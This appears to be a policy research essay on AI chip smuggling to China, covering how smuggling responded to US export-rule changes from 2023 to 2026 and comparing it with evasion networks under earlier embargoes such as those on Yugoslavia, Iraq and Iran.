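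There are fewer records of the Chinese side of the network because American investigators have little power to search offices or question witnesses in China. Shao is believed to be there, and many of the buyers and brokers presumably are too. If arrests outside China leave these people free to find another supplier, the Chinese side could survive the loss of its American insiders. Nobody outside China can yet tell whether this is happening.

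The largest uncertainty is the smuggling that no investigator or reporter has found. In the simplified calculation, known cases account for about 150,000 H100e, which leaves about 510,000 undetected if Epoch AI's median is right. Fewer than four schemes the size of Supermicro's could account for that, or almost 290 the size of Hao Global's. A few large schemes would fit the persistence view better, because the people in them would have contacts worth keeping, while hundreds of small ones would fit the arbitrage view.

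## What happened to chip smuggling each time the rules changed

The size of a smuggling scheme and the way smugglers responded to rule changes are both clues to whether the scheme would last. Between October 2023 and November 2026, the US government tightened its chip controls three times and loosened them twice.

The effect of each rule change is hard to isolate because Nvidia also released faster chips, world demand for computing power rose, and China imposed its own import limits, sometimes soon after an American decision. Nobody has measured smuggling month by month, so the evidence consists of yearly estimates, reporters' findings and black-market prices.

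### Growth after October 2023

Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, a weakened version of the H100, so they had less reason to pay extra for smuggled chips. The October rule ended those sales. Under all three views, smuggling should increase after such a change, and it seems to have done so. According to Epoch AI, CNAS judged in late 2023 that the volume was still fairly low but expected larger operations in future. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 smuggled chips. CNAS's forecast held up well, although one of the estimates supporting it also comes from CNAS.

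It is harder to tell how much of the growth the rule caused. Nvidia was making more H100s, so smugglers had more to divert, and companies everywhere wanted them. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 don't help separate these causes. They rise from 18 percent of the year's total in the first quarter to 33 percent in the last because Epoch AI assumed that smuggling followed H100 production with a delay of one quarter. The figures would have risen the same way even if the October rule had made no difference.

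The arbitrage view implies that newcomers would do the extra smuggling, whereas the persistence view implies that people already in the trade would. The two largest operations on Epoch AI's list are the Supermicro scheme, which allegedly began around October 2023, and Megaspeed, which was founded that year. On the public evidence, the people behind them were new to smuggling, which favours the arbitrage view. But they had experience in the server business, so they may have needed to build less than a complete outsider would.

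### The three months without the H20

The April 2025 restriction on the H20 removed a much larger legal supply. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s since the chip's introduction in 2024, which Epoch AI counts as about 220,000 H100 equivalents. Each H20 counts as 15 percent of an H100, so this is roughly 1.5 million chips.

The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips in China between April and July. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming slightly more than half were B200s. H20 imports would also have supplied about 44,000 H100e a quarter if they had arrived evenly over five quarters. Measured by peak speed, the smuggled chips could therefore have replaced all the H20s lost to the restriction. They would have been a much poorer replacement for running finished models, which depends more on memory,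 because there were only 24,000 of them, compared with nearly 300,000 H20s a quarter.

The $1 billion covers only the months when the restriction was in force, so without an earlier quarter for comparison, it does not show that the restriction increased smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100e a quarter, far more than the Financial Times found, so the finding is compatible with either low or high smuggling in that quarter. Epoch AI's model can't be used to determine which, because its allowance for larger dealers in those months comes from the same Financial Times report.

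The B200 also reached the black market at about this time. The Supermicro indictment dates the first diversions to April 2025, the month of the H20 restriction. Selling B200s to China was illegal before and after that month, and many buyers would have wanted them even if they could still have bought H20s. Some of the $1 billion therefore probably reflects demand for a better chip rather than the H20 restriction. Epoch AI thinks changes in the controls explain part of the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025, which seems fair.

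This time an established network may have handled much of the extra business. The Supermicro defendants had allegedly been operating for about 18 months when they sent $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of April and May. If those servers went to the dealers the Financial Times investigated, they would account for at least half of the total. Epoch AI could not tell how much the two overlap. If they overlap a lot, the 2023 rule drew new people into smuggling and the 2025 rule mainly brought more business to existing smugglers, as the persistence view would predict.

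### Two loosenings that Beijing cut short

When Washington allowed H20 exports again in July 2025, demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall, even though legal sales had not resumed. Buyers seem to have held back because they expected legal supply, which fits the arbitrage view that customers have no loyalty to smugglers. The fall in demand doesn't show how the smugglers responded. A dealer whose customers pause for a few weeks still has a supplier, and China restricted H20 imports before anyone could see whether dealers would leave the trade.

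The H200 should have been a better test, because it is a far stronger chip and more buyers would have accepted it in place of a smuggled one. President Trump's announcement came in December 2025, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, even though American officials had by then licensed a wider group of Chinese buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

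The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

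By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stock had nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the reported legal price of $27,000 each, the chips were worth about $16 billion.

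So nobody has tested how large legal sales would affect smuggling. Kerpen may be right that direct sales would draw buyers away from smugglers, but the H200 case provides almost no evidence for this.

Beijing's limits on the H20 were already hard to reconcile with the view that a determined state sustains the smugglers, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong make that view harder to defend. Beijing seems to want its technology companies to use foreign chips abroad and leave the home market to Chinese chipmakers. Weapons laboratories could still be an exception, and they might prefer not to be named on an American licence.

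Beijing's limits also mean that the price gap no longer depends only on American law. If the United States repealed its controls and China kept its import limits, a chip in Hong Kong would still sell for more in Shenzhen. Smugglers would have to deceive Chinese customs officers, who have had little part in the trade so far, and would risk prison in China. Some existing networks might be able to do this well because they already have buyers and freight handlers in the region. There is no public evidence that anyone has started moving the Hong Kong stock.

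### What happened to black-market prices in 2026

Prices for servers with the B300, a faster Blackwell chip than the B200, rose steeply after the H200 decision, which suggests that the decision did not relieve the shortage. If it had, some buyers should have switched to the H200, and prices for other smuggled chips should have eased. B300 server prices had already doubled to about $1.1 million earlier in the year, during the American crackdown and the Chinese customs freeze. By 9 November they had reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). On 26 November, a week after the newest American rule took effect, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put the price at up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the American price.

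Those last figures imply an American price of roughly $620,000. Assuming that it stayed the same all year, and leaving out running costs, the earlier break-even formula gives the share of shipments a smuggler could lose without losing money:

| Date in 2026 | Price of a B300 server in China | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the year | $1.1 million | 44% |
| 9 November | $2.8 million | 78% |
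| 26 November | up to $3.4 million | 82% |

The three prices may not be for identical machines, and the last is the top of a range, so the increase during November could be smaller than it looks. Smugglers also can't count on buying at the American price when suppliers are nervous. But even a smuggler who paid a broker twice the American price could lose more than three in five shipments and still break even by selling the rest at the November peak price.

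Most of the increase in the black-market price came before the November rule. Part of it reflects a worldwide shortage, which also raised the legal rental price of a B300 by 70 percent in the year to the end of October. But the black-market price more than doubled in less time, so the shortage cannot explain all of the increase.

High prices could mean that either fewer or more chips got through. In April, Epoch AI suggested that the breakup of several large operations might reduce the flow, which would raise prices if demand stayed the same. Stronger demand could also have increased both smuggling and prices, though prices would probably have risen less. Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show which happened.

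The price matters more to the persistence view than the volume does. In the entry-and-exit model, old networks have an advantage over new ones only within a limited range of profit margins. When servers sell for five times the American price, almost anyone who can obtain one can make money, even without experience or contacts. The market of late 2026 therefore offers little evidence about whether smugglers stay in business when margins are low.

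### Renting chips abroad instead of smuggling them

While smuggling was growing, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, provided they were not on a sanctions list and did not plan a prohibited use. A customer uploads its data and programs, runs them on the rented chips and downloads the results.

Some customers carried the data by hand. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers their employer had rented there, then take it home. That many servers normally hold 2,400 chips, as many as the dealer called "William" on Epoch AI's list allegedly supplied, and the company could use them without smuggling any hardware.

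The scale of renting is uncertain, but it was clearly large. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), found that the Californian server maker Aivres exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. They went to Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, which sell cloud services to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. At the price per H100e implied by the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Some of these chips may be among those missing from Megaspeed, so the two totals could overlap.

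Renting was also much cheaper than buying on the black market. A B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the startup Liquid Compute (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). At that price, renting eight for a year would cost about $541,000 (8 × 8,760 hours × $7.72). A smuggled server cost $2.8 million in early November, enough to rent the same number of chips for just over five years, by which time faster ones would have replaced them. Chinese customers may have paid more than the index price, but smuggling would have been cheaper only if they had paid several times as much.

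On the arbitrage view, smuggling should fade once buyers have a good substitute, even if the ban remains. Smuggling grew instead, so either renting was a poor substitute for many buyers or there was too little capacity to rent. Both explanations are plausible. A military supplier could not rent openly, a bank might refuse to send its records abroad, and a company that owns its servers does not have to worry that a provider will cut it off. There were also signs of a shortage by early November, when Downing reported that Nvidia wanted its rental partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business.

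The buyers still paying $2.8 million are therefore probably those who can't rent, and legal sales to ordinary companies would do little to deter them.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed most of the rental route. It requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

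Data-centre owners that already sold large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one risk losing access to American chips in future. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. This exemption may be hard to police, because an inspector who sees a rented chip in a rack cannot tell whether it is ranking videos or training a language model.

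To curb smuggling, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and BIS says it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

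The timing gave people in the chip trade some reason to doubt that the rule would last. Commerce issued it on 16 November, as President Trump set off for a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Trump often takes tough action on technology before such meetings, and that Commerce was under pressure over reports that it had ignored smuggling. A smuggler or data-centre owner who thinks the rule is meant for bargaining with China has a reason to wait rather than leave the business.

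Companies reacted within days. Nvidia told partners including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Malaysia told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the American rule. Data centres that had planned to serve Chinese customers began looking for American customers, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent to $7.19. The fall was small, and new B300 orders still took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so there was no general glut.

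Owners also began selling chips they no longer needed. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. Two people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and the president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace, said the rule had directly caused the surge.

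As a result, chips became easier to get outside China just as they were becoming more expensive inside it. A thousand B300s fill 125 servers, worth about $78 million at the American price and up to $425 million in Shenzhen. Many of the owners have already imported their chips legally and have just lost the customers they bought them for. Most will presumably sell to American or European buyers, since sending the chips to China would be a crime and demand elsewhere is strong. But smugglers would need only a few owners to accept a higher offer or avoid looking closely at who is buying.

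The end of legal renting should also push some Chinese tenants towards smuggled chips. As an illustration, if smuggled chips had to replace a quarter of the roughly 170,000 H100e in the Aivres shipments, demand would rise by about 42,000 H100e, close to the total the Financial Times found during the H20 ban. But a price five or six times the American one would put off many tenants, who could use Chinese chips, make do with less computing power, or put recommender systems on their rented chips and move other work home. Large companies with H200 licences could also run the chips they are allowed to keep abroad.

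A month of evidence can't show which of these they will choose. Stronger demand would explain the rise in the Shenzhen price from $2.8 million to $3.4 million, but dealers may also have raised their asking prices because they expected smuggling through Southeast Asia to get harder.

### Where the trade could move next

Vietnam and India are obvious places for smugglers to reroute chips. C4ADS had already found shipments of restricted chips passing through both countries on the way to China, and neither is among the five countries that now need licences. Japan is another possible route. Prosecutors allege in the December indictment that Liaw asked Sun to order servers for Megaspeed through a Japanese company after Supermicro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. If shipments to these three countries rise sharply in 2027 while those to Malaysia fall, some of the smuggling will probably have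 moved, although legitimate data centres might be moving for the same reason.

The United States itself may be a more convenient place to buy chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two Californian customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI of San Jose, whose parent company, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen. According to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and Nvidia's public filings count sales to it as domestic.

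RiCloud then agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The company's profit the year before was $609,000 (Deutscher, 2026, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*), so the lease was worth almost 200 times that. This is odd enough to justify an inspection, but it isn't evidence of smuggling. American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of breaking any rule.

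The other company is Aivres, which exported the $3 billion worth of Blackwell computers. It dropped the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, after the United States put Inspur on a trade blacklist in March 2023. Aivres is not on the list and has the highest rank in Nvidia's partner programme. Its history supports one part of the persistence view, that a business can keep its suppliers and customers when new rules restrict its owner. But Aivres, unlike a dedicated smuggling network, had an ordinary legal business to preserve.

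RiCloud, an American company with a Chinese parent, would need a licence to send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, because an older requirement still applies to any company whose ultimate parent is in China. The exemption for the five countries covers firms that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent, but it doesn't remove that requirement. The rules are easier to evade earlier, when the chips are bought, because a sale from Nvidia to a buyer in San Jose is not an export and needs no licence. Officials would have to notice if the servers later left the country.

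The new limits on renting have a similar gap. They apply to chips shipped to data centres abroad, so they do not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in California. If the limits led Chinese tenants to move there, the tenants would still get their computing power, but the business would come under American jurisdiction, where investigators can search offices and question staff. Washington might prefer this to having them rent in Malaysia.

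The investigation also identified Topmost, a company with reported links to a Californian businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling chips to China. Topmost's website describes it as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had reported to the authorities. Small resellers like Topmost can buy a few servers at a time inside the United States, and a rule aimed at five foreign countries affects them only once the goods are being shipped abroad.

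CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), also published in December, describes a company in Southeast Asia that calls itself one of Nvidia's core strategic partners. The Chinese government owns part of the company, which works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. This case is more relevant than another front company would be to the view that the state keeps suppliers in business. A government that owns part of a legitimate Nvidia customer may have less need to pay smugglers, and it would keep its stake whether the export rules loosened or tightened.

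## What became of older evasion routes after embargoes ended

No US government has fully lifted the controls on AI chips, but several older embargoes have ended. The most useful comparison is the United Nations embargo on Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, from May 1992 to November 1995. Smugglers used routes through several neighbouring countries and Montenegro itself. The embargo ended for all these smugglers at once, but their businesses developed very differently afterwards.

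### Bulgaria's hidden transit trade

Dadak, in *The 1992-96 Bulgarian trade data puzzle*, found the Bulgarian route by comparing official figures on Bulgaria's foreign trade from commercial banks and customs offices. In 1994 the banks' figures rose by 95 percent for exports and 91 percent for imports, but the customs figures showed no such increase.

Bulgaria's exports rose by about $4.5 billion, when its GDP was roughly $10 billion. If Bulgarian firms had produced the extra goods, GDP in dollars should have grown by more than 40 percent. Real growth that year was 1.8 percent, and energy consumption fell. Dadak concludes that very large quantities of goods were passing through Bulgaria to Yugoslavia.

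The difference between the two sets of figures was very large in 1994 and 1995, still significant in the first quarter of 1996, and small after that. So the hidden trade seems to have ended within about four months of the embargo's end, as the arbitrage view predicts.

However, the figures indicate only whether traders were hiding their goods. A Bulgarian fuel dealer who kept supplying the same customer in Belgrade would have had no reason to avoid customs once the trade was legal, so those sales would no longer have added to the discrepancy. The same people may have kept working together after the smuggling stopped.

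Some Bulgarian border businesses were harder to get rid of. The Center for the Study of Democracy (2007), a research institute in Sofia, describes duty-free shops and petrol stations that every government since the early 1990s had protected. When Bulgaria joined the European Union, a new law let owners who lost sites on roads into the country open new ones on roads out of it. These owners had not necessarily traded with Yugoslavia during the embargo, but their businesses show how long a border business can last with political protection.

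### Albania's deposit-taking companies

In Albania, several large companies, including VEFA, Gjallica and Kamberi, took deposits and paid high interest. Many people believed the companies' money came from crime, including smuggling into Yugoslavia. When the embargo on Yugoslavia ended, the companies lost an important source of income, according to Jarvis (2000) in *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes*. In January 1996 the leading companies raised their interest rates from 4 or 5 percent a month to 6 percent. They became pyramid schemes, probably early that year, and paid earlier investors with money from later ones.

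By November 1996 Albania's pyramid schemes owed $1.2 billion, almost half the country's GDP. They then collapsed, and about 2,000 people died in the violence that followed.

These companies owed their depositors interest every month, so they could not stop work and wait cheaply for the next embargo. The idea that a smuggling network can lie dormant therefore applies best to networks with little debt.

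The loss of smuggling income was only one cause of the disaster. Albania also had weak banks, a government that supported the companies, and an approaching election that prompted the companies to raise their rates again. Two schemes, Xhafferi and Populli, attracted nearly 2 million depositors between them, compared with VEFA's 85,000. Both were founded in 1996, after the embargo, so they had no smuggling income to lose.

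### Cigarettes through Montenegro

Montenegro's cigarette smuggling continued on a very large scale after the embargo. Italian prosecutors alleged that two Italian mafia groups moved a billion cigarettes a month through Montenegro from 1994 to 2002, according to *The Montenegro Connection* by CIN, a Bosnian centre for investigative reporting. Speedboats took the cigarettes from the port of Bar to Italy at night, in about two hours. A state company, MTT, allegedly controlled the trade and collected a "transit tax" from the smugglers.

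Prosecutors accused Milo Đukanović, who was prime minister or president throughout that period, of running the scheme. He denied this and has said the trade raised money for the country while it was under sanctions. Prosecutors removed him from the indictment in 2009, citing diplomatic immunity.

The amount of money involved is uncertain. According to testimony in the Italian investigation, the smugglers paid $63 a case, of which $30 went to a Montenegrin company that ran a warehouse in Bar and the rest to private accounts. At 100,000 cases a month, that comes to about $76 million a year, a lot of money for a republic of about 600,000 people. Ratko Knežević, a former ally of Đukanović, reported estimates of up to $700 million a year for the government alone. The lower figure has a clearer basis, though it leaves out anything officials earned from other sources.

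Cigarette smuggling survived the end of the embargo on Yugoslavia because its customers were in Italy, where taxes still made cigarettes expensive after the sanctions were lifted. CIN's *Smuggling Infiltrates the Balkans* likewise attributes cigarette smuggling to the large price gap between south-eastern and western Europe.

The embargo did not create this trade either. The Italian groups had used Albanian ports and switched to Montenegro when those ports became unreliable. But during the embargo Montenegro's government needed money and, if the prosecutors were right, was willing to protect smugglers to get it. Hajdinjak's *Smuggling in Southeast Europe* found officially approved smuggling in the Yugoslav states that were at war, but no open government patronage in Albania, Bulgaria, Macedonia or Romania.

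Italian pressure did more than the end of sanctions to shut down the speedboat route. In 2001 Italy introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for mafia-linked tobacco smuggling, and police arrested an alleged organiser of the scheme. By 2009 law enforcement officials broadly agreed that smuggling sponsored by the Montenegrin state was over.

Smuggling through Montenegro later revived. CIN's *St. Nikola Island Front for Cigarette Smuggling* reports that Italian police arrested 42 people in September 2013 after an investigation into cigarettes brought by boat from Montenegro. In *Cigarette Smugglers Find Safe Harbour In Montenegro, Again*, Prebreza, Vesovic and colleagues identified 17 to 20 suspicious shipments from the port of Bar since 2014. The paperwork usually gave Libya as the destination, but the Greek coastguard caught one crew unloading 34 million cigarettes on a beach in Crete.

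MANS, a Montenegrin anti-corruption group, found a larger scheme in 2020 and early 2021. A company and two customs officers had falsified papers for the export of 24.5 million cartons to Libya. At the usual 200 cigarettes per carton, that is 4.9 billion cigarettes. The three sources imply these volumes:

| Period | Evidence | Total cigarettes | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | Italian court records (CIN) | about 100 billion | 1 billion |
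| 2014–2017 | Suspicious shipments (Prebreza and colleagues) | up to 840 million | about 20 million |
| 2020 to early 2021 | Falsified export papers (MANS) | about 4.9 billion | about 350 million |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because each comes from a different kind of evidence and the 2014–2017 row covers only the shipments that reporters could trace. Still, they suggest that the trade never returned to its old size.

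The people had largely changed as well. Prebreza and colleagues describe offshore companies that used fishing boats and small cargo ships. One of these companies was registered in Liberia and operated from a warehouse in Bar. But the port and much of the country's political leadership were the same. This evidence suggests that the location and its protectors lasted longer than any particular network of smugglers.

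Đukanović's party lost power in December 2020 after three decades. *Stubbing out cigarette smuggling in Montenegro?*, by the Global Initiative, an international organisation that studies organised crime, reports that the new government decided in summer 2021 to ban tobacco storage in the port's free zone. The trade did not stop at once. Montenegro still ranked third, behind Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, in the European Union's figures for illegal cigarettes seized in 2023, according to Periskopi's *A fifth of cigarettes confiscated in EU, originating in Montenegro*.

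The Government of Montenegro says that illicit tobacco consumption in 2025 was the lowest since monitoring began. The figure comes from a KPMG study for the tobacco company Philip Morris International. It covers what people smoke in Montenegro, so it is little evidence of how many cigarettes pass through. Tobacconomics, a research programme on tobacco taxes, also found that the country's illicit market shrank while taxes rose. Higher taxes should have made smuggling more profitable, so something else, probably better enforcement, must have outweighed that effect.

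### Why the same embargo left different amounts of smuggling

Serbia and Montenegro were republics of the same country when they were under embargo. Illegal products now make up 6.5 percent of tobacco consumption in Serbia and 27.9 percent in Montenegro, according to survey results in Tobacco Reporter's *A Never-Ending Fight*. The embargo alone can't explain why Montenegro's share is so much higher.

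Serbian smugglers seem to have kept operating despite their small home market. In 2003, eight years after the embargo, IWPR, a journalism organisation, reported that gangs from the former Yugoslavia still dominated cigarette smuggling in Europe. Belgrade's Zemun gang, whose members were suspects in the murder of Serbia's prime minister that year, was believed to have run a network that smuggled cigarettes, fuel, guns and drugs.

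Fuel smuggling also continued in the Balkans after the embargo on Yugoslavia ended. During the embargo, smugglers brought in fuel that the country could not legally buy. Three decades later, smugglers were mainly avoiding excise and customs duties (Global Initiative, 2023). The roads and river crossings used during the embargo were equally useful for this purpose.

War may also explain the region's smuggling. *Internal Conflicts and Shadow Economies*, which covers 1971 to 2012, finds that civil conflict enlarges the unrecorded part of an economy, in the country at war and in its neighbours. Yugoslavia had wars and sanctions at the same time, so some of the crime attributed to the embargo would probably have happened without it.

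### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

In Iraq, the government organised much of the evasion. The United Nations banned most trade with the country in August 1990, but from 1996 it let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saddam Hussein's officials demanded surcharges from companies that bought the oil and kickbacks from those that supplied the goods. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, put these payments at about $1.8 billion. Iraq earned several times as much by selling oil outside the programme, mainly to Jordan, Turkey and Syria.

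In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early credits an extensive evasion network with helping to keep Saddam Hussein in power. The American-led invasion removed Saddam in April 2003, and the Security Council lifted the trade sanctions the following month. Once the UN's oil-for-food programme ended, Iraqi officials could no longer use it to extract kickbacks from foreign suppliers.

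Fuel smuggling from Iraq continued after the embargo ended in 2003 because subsidies kept petrol and diesel far cheaper there than in neighbouring countries. Before then, smugglers had moved oil because the embargo stopped Iraq from selling it freely.

This is only limited evidence that old networks survived, because the invasion also destroyed much of Iraq's border policing. Newcomers could start smuggling easily, and cheap fuel would have attracted them even without an earlier embargo.

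### Iran and the merchants of Dubai

Iran is the closest older example of controls being loosened and then tightened again. Most international sanctions related to its nuclear programme ended in January 2016. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in May 2018, and the American sanctions were back in force by November.

The relief was too limited to show whether Iran's suppliers would have left the business. The United States kept its ban on most American trade with Iran, so a trader in Dubai had the same reason to send American machine parts across the Gulf in 2017 as in 2012. The relief changed the oil trade more, because Iran could again sell openly to European refineries and had less need to disguise its cargoes.

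Dubai had been the main centre for evading American sanctions on Iran for about 30 years when *Busted Sanctions* described its role in 2012. Over 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated there, and more than 200 ships left for Iran every day. A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network had also used the city.

The gold trade of 2012 shows how quickly a place like Dubai can take on new business. After Iran lost access to the main international system for bank messages, it used the Turkish lira it earned from selling gas to buy gold, which the international sanctions did not cover. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. When the trade drew scrutiny, couriers began taking the gold to Dubai instead, and Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August.

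The August shipments weighed 36 tonnes. Each courier could legally bring in 50 kilograms, so the shipments would have required at least 720 trips. Dubai's businesses already had the ships, offices and customers for their other exports to Iran, so they did not have to set up a new network for gold.

The trade was vulnerable to pressure, however, and a new American law soon curbed Turkey's part in it. The *Busted Sanctions* chapter on the Emirates finds that changes in American policy between 2006 and 2013 had finally begun to reduce evasion there too.

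Iran was using the Emirates extensively again within five years of the sanctions' return. Lynch cites a 2023 study in which an Iranian petrochemical company used exchange houses in the Emirates to handle sales worth billions of dollars. This suggests the hub was working but doesn't show whether the same people had kept their contacts through the period of relief or others had replaced them. A list of firms active before 2016 and after 2018, with their owners, would help answer that.

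Iran's suppliers had good reason to keep their contacts. In the earlier invented example, an idle network costs $100,000 a year to maintain and saves $3.5 million if it is needed again. Keeping it for the 28 months between January 2016 and May 2018 would have cost about $233,000. Ignoring interest, that is worthwhile if the chance of sanctions returning is better than one in 15. In 2016 Trump was already campaigning against the agreement.

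### Rhodesia and South Africa

Before 1990 the United Nations had imposed sanctions only twice, according to *Are Smart Sanctions Feasible?* (Tostensen and Bull, 2002). It placed a trade embargo on Rhodesia's white minority government in 1966 and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977.

Rhodesia's sanctions evasion plausibly turned back into ordinary trade, since some of the country's most important suppliers were large legal companies. In 1978 a British inquiry reported that subsidiaries of Shell and BP had helped keep Rhodesia supplied with oil, and that British officials had known about it.

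Sanctions on Rhodesia ended in December 1979, shortly before the country became Zimbabwe. Oil companies could then supply it openly with the refineries and tankers they already had, and had no separate smuggling business to close. It is much less clear what became of the small brokers who had disguised the origin of Rhodesian exports. Some may have gone into lawful trade and others into evading new embargoes.

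South Africa's secret arms buyers had worked mainly for the state, which could buy weapons openly after the embargo ended in 1994. If such networks depend on state demand, most of these buyers should have lost their work. That probably happened, but too little is publicly known about their later careers to say how many found other governments to work for.

### Russia since 2022 and the making of new routes

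The Russian case is better evidence of how evasion routes form than of how they end. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments barred sales of advanced chips and many ordinary electronic parts to Russia. Russian buyers turned to traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey, Central Asia and the Gulf. CNAS (2023) notes that such workarounds develop over time, so governments have to keep adding sanctions to maintain pressure.

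Early's research helps explain why evaders choose such places. *Busted Sanctions* examines 96 cases of American sanctions from 1950 to 2002 and finds that third countries help with evasion mostly because their businesses can profit from it. The countries most likely to help are large, open economies that are close to the target and already trade with it. Allies of the United States are also more likely to help, as Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* had already found for 77 cases up to 1990. One explanation is that an ally can protect its traders with less fear of American punishment.

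Malaysia, Singapore and Japan, which all appear in the allegations about AI chips, largely fit this description. They have open economies and trade heavily in electronics with China, and Japan is an American ally. Those trade ties probably reduce a smuggler's setup costs.

However, most third countries don't profit from sanctions. Nisticò reports that neighbours of sanctioned countries lose trade on average, although some gain. *Do China and Russia Undermine US Sanctions?* found no systematic evasion by either country between 1995 and 2019. China's trade with the targets of American sanctions fell even more than America's did. These results are compatible with Early's if evasion happens mainly in a few hubs, because an average across many countries would hide it. The data also end before 2022, so they can't show how China has treated Russia since.

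Hubs depend on banks, so American officials have put pressure on the banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. Many banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China then delayed or refused payments from Russian customers. Some trade moved to smaller banks and intermediaries, at higher cost.

Punishing some firms for violating sanctions may also deter others. Early and colleagues studied American sanctions enforcement from 2003 to 2015 and found that more enforcement was associated with significant declines in trade between third countries and sanctioned ones, even when the penalized firms were based elsewhere. One possible reason is that banks stop serving risky customers after seeing another bank fined. The study shows a correlation, though, and some of the lost trade may have been legal.

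Smugglers can operate without banks, but moving large amounts of cash is difficult. Italian investigators alleged that between 1997 and 2000 the Montenegrin cigarette trade used 15 couriers to carry more than a billion Deutschmarks to Cyprus on 178 flights, or over 5 million a flight. A business buying Nvidia servers through a reputable manufacturer would find it hard to pay in cash.

### Whether sanctions leave a larger informal economy

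Case studies cover only a few embargoes, so economists and political scientists have also looked for general effects. Many measure the informal economy, the work and trade that people keep out of official records. Early and Peksen (2019), in *Searching in the Shadows*, found strong evidence in worldwide data from 1971 to 2005 that sanctions enlarge the informal economies of the countries they target.

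Sanctions can have the same effect on the countries that impose them if the target retaliates. Lynch cites surveys from Lithuania before and after Russia restricted food imports from the EU in 2014. The share of people receiving illegal wage payments rose from 17 to 47 percent, and the share working entirely off the books rose from 14 to 28 percent, though the sanctions were only part of the cause.

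Like Lynch's results on offshore money, these findings concern how people enter illegal business, not whether they stay in it after sanctions end. To test whether they stay, researchers would have to compare countries several years after sanctions ended with similar countries that were never sanctioned. The informal economy is also a broad measure that includes both a farm labourer paid in cash and a broker with contacts in three ports, and the two might respond quite differently to sanctions relief.

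*Out of the shadows or into the dark?* (Blanton, Early and Peksen, 2018) comes closer to addressing what happens when sanctions are lifted. In data from 145 countries between 1971 and 2012, greater openness to the world economy was associated with a smaller informal sector. Lifting sanctions should make a country more open, so its informal economy might shrink. But the study also found larger informal economies in countries under International Monetary Fund programmes, which a government with damaged finances may need after an embargo. The two effects could partly cancel out.

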